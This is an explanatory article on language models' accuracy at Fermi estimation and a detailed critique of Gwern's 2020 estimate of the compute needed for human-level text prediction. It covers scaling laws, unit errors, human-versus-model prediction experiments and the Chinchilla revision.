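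Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered evenly around the true value, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. But about 90% of the variation in error came from mistakes that a model repeated each time it answered the same question. When copies of a model could see one another's answers and revise their own, they agreed much more but were hardly any more accurate.

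Fortuna and Bertalanič also had models list the factors and let a program multiply them. This increased the average error by about half an order of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Better arithmetic didn't help because the models were choosing bad factors.

These models were fairly small, and the researchers had switched off their extended reasoning. One version of the instructions asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't affect the answer. Larger models that reason first may do much better.

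Averaging worked better in *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fit in a measuring cup and took the median of 30 answers. For one version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, this cut the average error from 29 times the true value to about half the true value. GPT-4 hardly improved. A median ignores a few wild answers, so it helps most when a model gives them only some of the time. When Fortuna and Bertalanič put the marble questions to their own models, averaging typically reduced the error by 2%, though it reduced one model's error by 22%.

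Models also underestimate how wrong they might be. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges that were 99% likely to contain the answer, and on average only about 65% did. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges did so 64% of the time. The researchers fixed this by testing models on questions with known answers and widening later ranges accordingly. People are overconfident too. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the true value, but only 11% were.

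The most relevant test of estimating unpublished numbers is *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025). It asked language models to estimate obscure averages calculated from large datasets, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates based on five real cases. OpenAI's o4-mini beat a sample of five 74% of the time on health questions but only 37% on salaries, and it beat a sample of 30 salaries just 9% of the time. Combining its estimate with five real cases was better than using the five cases alone about 70% of the time. So it is worth collecting even a little data and combining it with the rough estimate.

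By late 2026 the models in the three 2025 studies were well behind the best available, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. Testing the newest models on questions with known answers would show how much they have improved. QURI's *$300 Fermi Model Competition*, held in February 2025, took a different approach. It invited people to let AI do most of the work, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the entries. Surprise counted for 40% of the score, and robustness, relevance and quality for 20% each. Rewarding surprise so heavily is risky, because mistakes can easily produce surprising answers.

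One entrant estimated how many lives people in the West could save by giving 10% of their income, about $4 trillion a year, to effective charities. At $3,000 per life, this would save 1.3 billion lives a year, more than 20 times the number of people who die each year. The entrant avoided this result by assuming that charities would run out of good opportunities after saving about 12 million people a year. The correction is sensible, but it means the final answer of 12 million is the entrant's own assumption.

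The winner was dmartin80, apparently for an estimate that climate migration would lead to almost 300,000 extra patents over 30 years. QURI had first announced a different result. Then a participant found a calculation error in the scoring app, and correcting it gave dmartin80 a much higher score for surprise.

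## How did Gwern estimate the compute for human-level text prediction, and has it held up?

Gwern's best-known estimate about AI is in a footnote to the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues that neural networks become more intelligent mainly by growing larger and training on more data with more computing power. Gwern wrote it in response to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2.

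Training GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million, and some researchers doubted that the field could afford to scale much further. Gwern replied with a rough comparison to the Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion in 1946, or about $28 billion today. He put GPT-3 at a little over 0.01% of that cost and a version 100 times bigger at up to 1%. With both costs in today's money, the shares are closer to 0.02% and 2%, but a large company could still afford 2%.

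Companies soon paid for it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* (Liu 2023) cites a rumor that training it took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), 64 times as many as GPT-3. When asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more. Microsoft and Google had each been spending about $25 billion a year on capital investments, nearly the cost of the Manhattan Project.

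### From loss to compute

The footnote asks a harder question: how much computing power would a model need to predict text as well as a person?

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, which is 4 for this model, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

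A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute, the total FLOP used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that ten times more compute, spent well, reduces the loss by about 11%. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude and saw hardly any departure from it. Gwern took the formula from their graph:

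loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.73. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Assume that GPT-3 makes twice the error of a human, so that human loss is about 0.86.
2. Solve the formula for the compute that gives this loss: (2.57 ÷ 0.86)^(1/0.048) ≈ 8 billion petaflop/s-days.
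3. Divide by 3,640. The model needs 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Gwern gets two dates from this. The first, 2027, assumes that the compute in the largest AI projects would keep doubling every 3.4 months. It would then grow 2.2 million times in 22 doublings (21 is closer), or 6.3 years, and a model would match humans. The second, 2038, assumes that the cost of a fixed level of performance would keep halving every 16 months. A model with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute would have cost on the order of $10 trillion in 2020, and after 14 halvings it would cost $1 billion.

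The first date assumes that somebody pays whatever the compute costs, and the second that nobody pays more than $1 billion. The two trends together imply that matching humans in 2027 would still cost about $400 billion. Gwern didn't put much faith in the 2027 date, noting that most people expected the trend in compute to break down soon and that "this sort of prediction is a good reason why". In the footnote, Gwern also admitted to extrapolating the curve "irresponsibly".

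### Why small errors matter so much

In this formula, compute varies as the loss to the power −20.8. The compute estimate falls about sevenfold if human loss is 10% higher than Gwern assumed, and rises ninefold if it is 10% lower. Even rounding half of GPT-3's loss from 0.867 to 0.86 adds 18% to the estimate.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that humans make half as many errors. Gwern found no human scores for web pages, which the scaling law applies to, so he had to take the ratio from other tests. One was LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-3's perplexity on it was 3.0, or 1.9 when given some examples, while an OpenAI blog post listed human perplexity as 1 to 2 without citing a source. Gwern suspected that OpenAI had guessed this range from the way the test was built, since LAMBADA includes only passages that two people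 had completed correctly.

On another test, a collection of shuffled news sentences, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43, compared with a human figure of 12. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) explains that the human figure was extrapolated, not measured. Researchers had asked people to rate how human various sentences looked, fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of some weak language models, and extended the curve far beyond the best of those models.

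These scores are all perplexities, but Gwern applied the ratio to the loss and called 1.73 a perplexity in the footnote. A loss of 1.73 nats is a perplexity of 5.7. Halving that gives a perplexity of 2.8, or a loss of 1.04, which lowers the estimate from 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to about 42,000 times. Gwern's method would then give dates of 2024 and 2030 instead of 2027 and 2038.

| Assumption | Human loss | Multiple of GPT-3's compute | FLOP |
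|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern's estimate | 0.86 | 2.2 million | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Human loss 10% higher | 0.95 | 300,000 | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Human loss 10% lower | 0.77 | 20 million | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| Humans have half the perplexity | 1.04 | 42,000 | 1 × 10²⁸ |
| Exponent of 0.040 instead of 0.048 | 0.86 | 41 million | 1 × 10³¹ |

The researcher Lukas Finnveden, who published a more detailed forecast in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, found Gwern's method odd for another reason. Gwern took the human comparison largely from LAMBADA but used the rate at which models improved with scale on ordinary text, which was much slower than the rate on LAMBADA. Finnveden thought that if progress continued at the faster rate, about 10²⁷ FLOP might be enough to match ordinary human workers on the tests most like text prediction, 700 times less than Gwern's figure. At the slower rate, Finnveden's answer for LAMBADA was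 about 10³⁰ FLOP, close to Gwern's.

Finnveden also objected that Gwern hadn't allowed for an expected change in the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas contradict each other if extended far enough. According to them, the best use of more compute is mostly to enlarge the model, with data growing only as compute to the power 0.27. But loss can't fall faster than data to the power −0.095, which is equivalent to compute to the power −0.026. That is about half as steep as the law for compute, so at some point there won't be enough data to keep the loss on the line. Gwern knew this and wrote in the essay that he expected "harder diminishing returns" after another 100 to 1,000 times more compute, but the footnote continues the same line for a further factor of about 2,000.

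### A mix-up between nats and bits

According to the essay, GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.32 to 1.73. The 3.32 figure is in bits, because Gwern calculated it as the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10.

The loss of 1.73 that Brown and colleagues report for GPT-3 is almost certainly in nats. Kaplan and colleagues measure loss in nats, and their formula predicts a nearly identical 1.76 for GPT-3's compute, whereas GPT-3's loss would be about 2.5 in bits. The comparable figure for GPT-2 is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. Finnveden's post gives a similar loss, 2.2, for a model of GPT-2's size.

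GPT-3 therefore reduced the loss by about 25%, not 50%. The mix-up in units doesn't affect the 2.2 million, which depends only on the ratio between two losses in the same unit. But it does affect one of the essay's main questions. Gwern calculated that 1,000 times more compute would lower the loss by about another 30%, and asked what new abilities this might bring if a 50% drop had brought so many. In consistent units, the next drop would have been slightly larger than GPT-3's.

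Units cause more trouble for the human side of the comparison. Elsewhere, the essay says people can predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. This is near the bottom of the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits that the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by having people guess the next letter. In 2022 Finnveden asked how 0.7 could be consistent with newer research in which the loss could never go below 1.69. Gwern replied that these were "apples & oranges", because 0.7 was in bits per character and 1.69 was in nats per token. Gwern guessed that a token was about three characters long, but another commenter measured a sample of web text and got 4.4.

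This conversion undermines the footnote. At 4.4 characters per token, the essay's human figure of 0.7 bits per character is about 2.1 nats per token. GPT-3's loss was already lower than that, so by this figure it needed no more compute to match humans. The footnote's human loss of 0.86 nats per token would be 0.28 bits per character, less than half of Shannon's lowest estimate. The comparison is rough because Shannon's subjects were reading a biography of Thomas Jefferson, not web pages.

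### Are people any good at predicting text?

Shlegeris and colleagues tested this directly by showing 60 people random web text and asking them to guess each next token, revealing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

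Language models are trained to assign a probability to every possible next token, not just to guess the likeliest one, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in a second experiment, the researchers showed people two candidates, the real next token and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be real. They used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate human perplexity, which was worse than the small GPT-2's.

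The second result is weaker than the first. It assumes that everyone would give the same probabilities, players could give only 11 possible answers, and some found the scoring confusing. Badly calibrated players score poorly even if they know the language well. In both games, people had to deal with tokens that are fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole words in the guessing game, the gap narrowed considerably.

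*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that its estimate of human perplexity is worse than Shannon's. It converts Shannon's range to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token and suggests that his two subjects, one of them his wife Mary, may have been more skilled or practiced. GPT-3's perplexity of 5.7 is better than even the low end of Shannon's range. A reader objected that people call a Go program superhuman when it beats players who have trained for years, and nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. That's a reasonable objection to the word "superhuman", but Gwern was asking about ordinary human performance.

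Later models have moved further ahead of people at predicting text. Psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is, because people read predictable words faster. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. Since then, better models have matched reading times less well, because they can predict words that surprise people.

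Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. Many readers couldn't complete "Elvis Presley was born in" with "Tupelo", but a model probably could. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. Models also have perfect access to everything earlier in the text, so they don't lose track of the minor characters in a Russian novel.

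This weakens Gwern's reason for caring about the human level, which is that a model that predicted every string as well as a person could replace people in any text-writing job. That may be true, but the footnote uses an average, and a model can beat people on average by remembering names and facts while doing much worse wherever the next word depends on reasoning. GPT-2 predicted text better than the people in these experiments, but it clearly couldn't do their jobs.

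The essay explains why. Always choosing the right pronoun for Janelle, rather than guessing, would lower a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and Gwern thought that errors of logic and common sense account for far smaller amounts. If so, the total loss is a very poor measure of whether a model has learned to avoid them. A reader made a similar point to Gwern in 2020, saying that superhuman memory could help a model outperform people at this task and that models might already have done so on some dataset.

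### The Chinchilla revision

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues revised the scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

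The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues had measured short training runs. Models learn best when their learning rate, the size of each adjustment, falls on a schedule that fits the length of the run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and took the losses for short runs from partway through longer ones. This made training on less data look less effective than it is, and contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

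The new law also has a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but the 1.69 stays. It represents the unpredictability of text, which even a perfect predictor couldn't remove. Gwern's formula has no such term, so its predicted loss falls toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that the curve must flatten before reaching zero. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimated floors for other kinds of data, such as images, but showed only the total loss for language.

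With GPT-3's size and data, the new formula gives a loss of 2.00, which differs from 1.73 because the two teams used different text and tokens. Using all of Gwern's 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP optimally would lower it only to about 1.72. Half of GPT-3's loss would be 1.00, which is far below the floor, so no amount of compute could reach it, and neither could a human.

The 1.69 is itself an extrapolation from models with at most 16 billion parameters, so its exact value is unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ from one range to another. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the old and new laws are similar over a middle range of compute but diverge strongly above about 10²² FLOP. Gwern's estimate is 70 million times that amount. Still, prediction loss on text must have some floor, and leaving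 it out matters most in an extrapolation this long.

### The position in late 2026

Compute has grown quickly, but not as quickly as the 2027 date required. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant a thousandfold increase in the 34 months between the announcements of GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the rumor about GPT-4 is right, the actual increase was 64-fold, or one doubling every 5.7 months. At that pace, training runs would reach 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute in 2030. If that pace has held since GPT-4, the largest run in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Gwern's figure of 7 × 10²⁹. A run of the size Gwern estimated would cost about $4 trillion at the 2023 rental prices Liu used, with chips running at 30% of their top speed.

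Developers also no longer aim only for the lowest loss their training budget allows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

Gwern's broader forecast has held up much better than the footnote. In the essay, Gwern wondered whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, and whether people would soon be casually discussing models that were 100 times the size, trained on 100 times the data (including video and images), and acting as agents on thousands of tasks such as coding. A note added to the essay in October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." By late 2026, the best models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.
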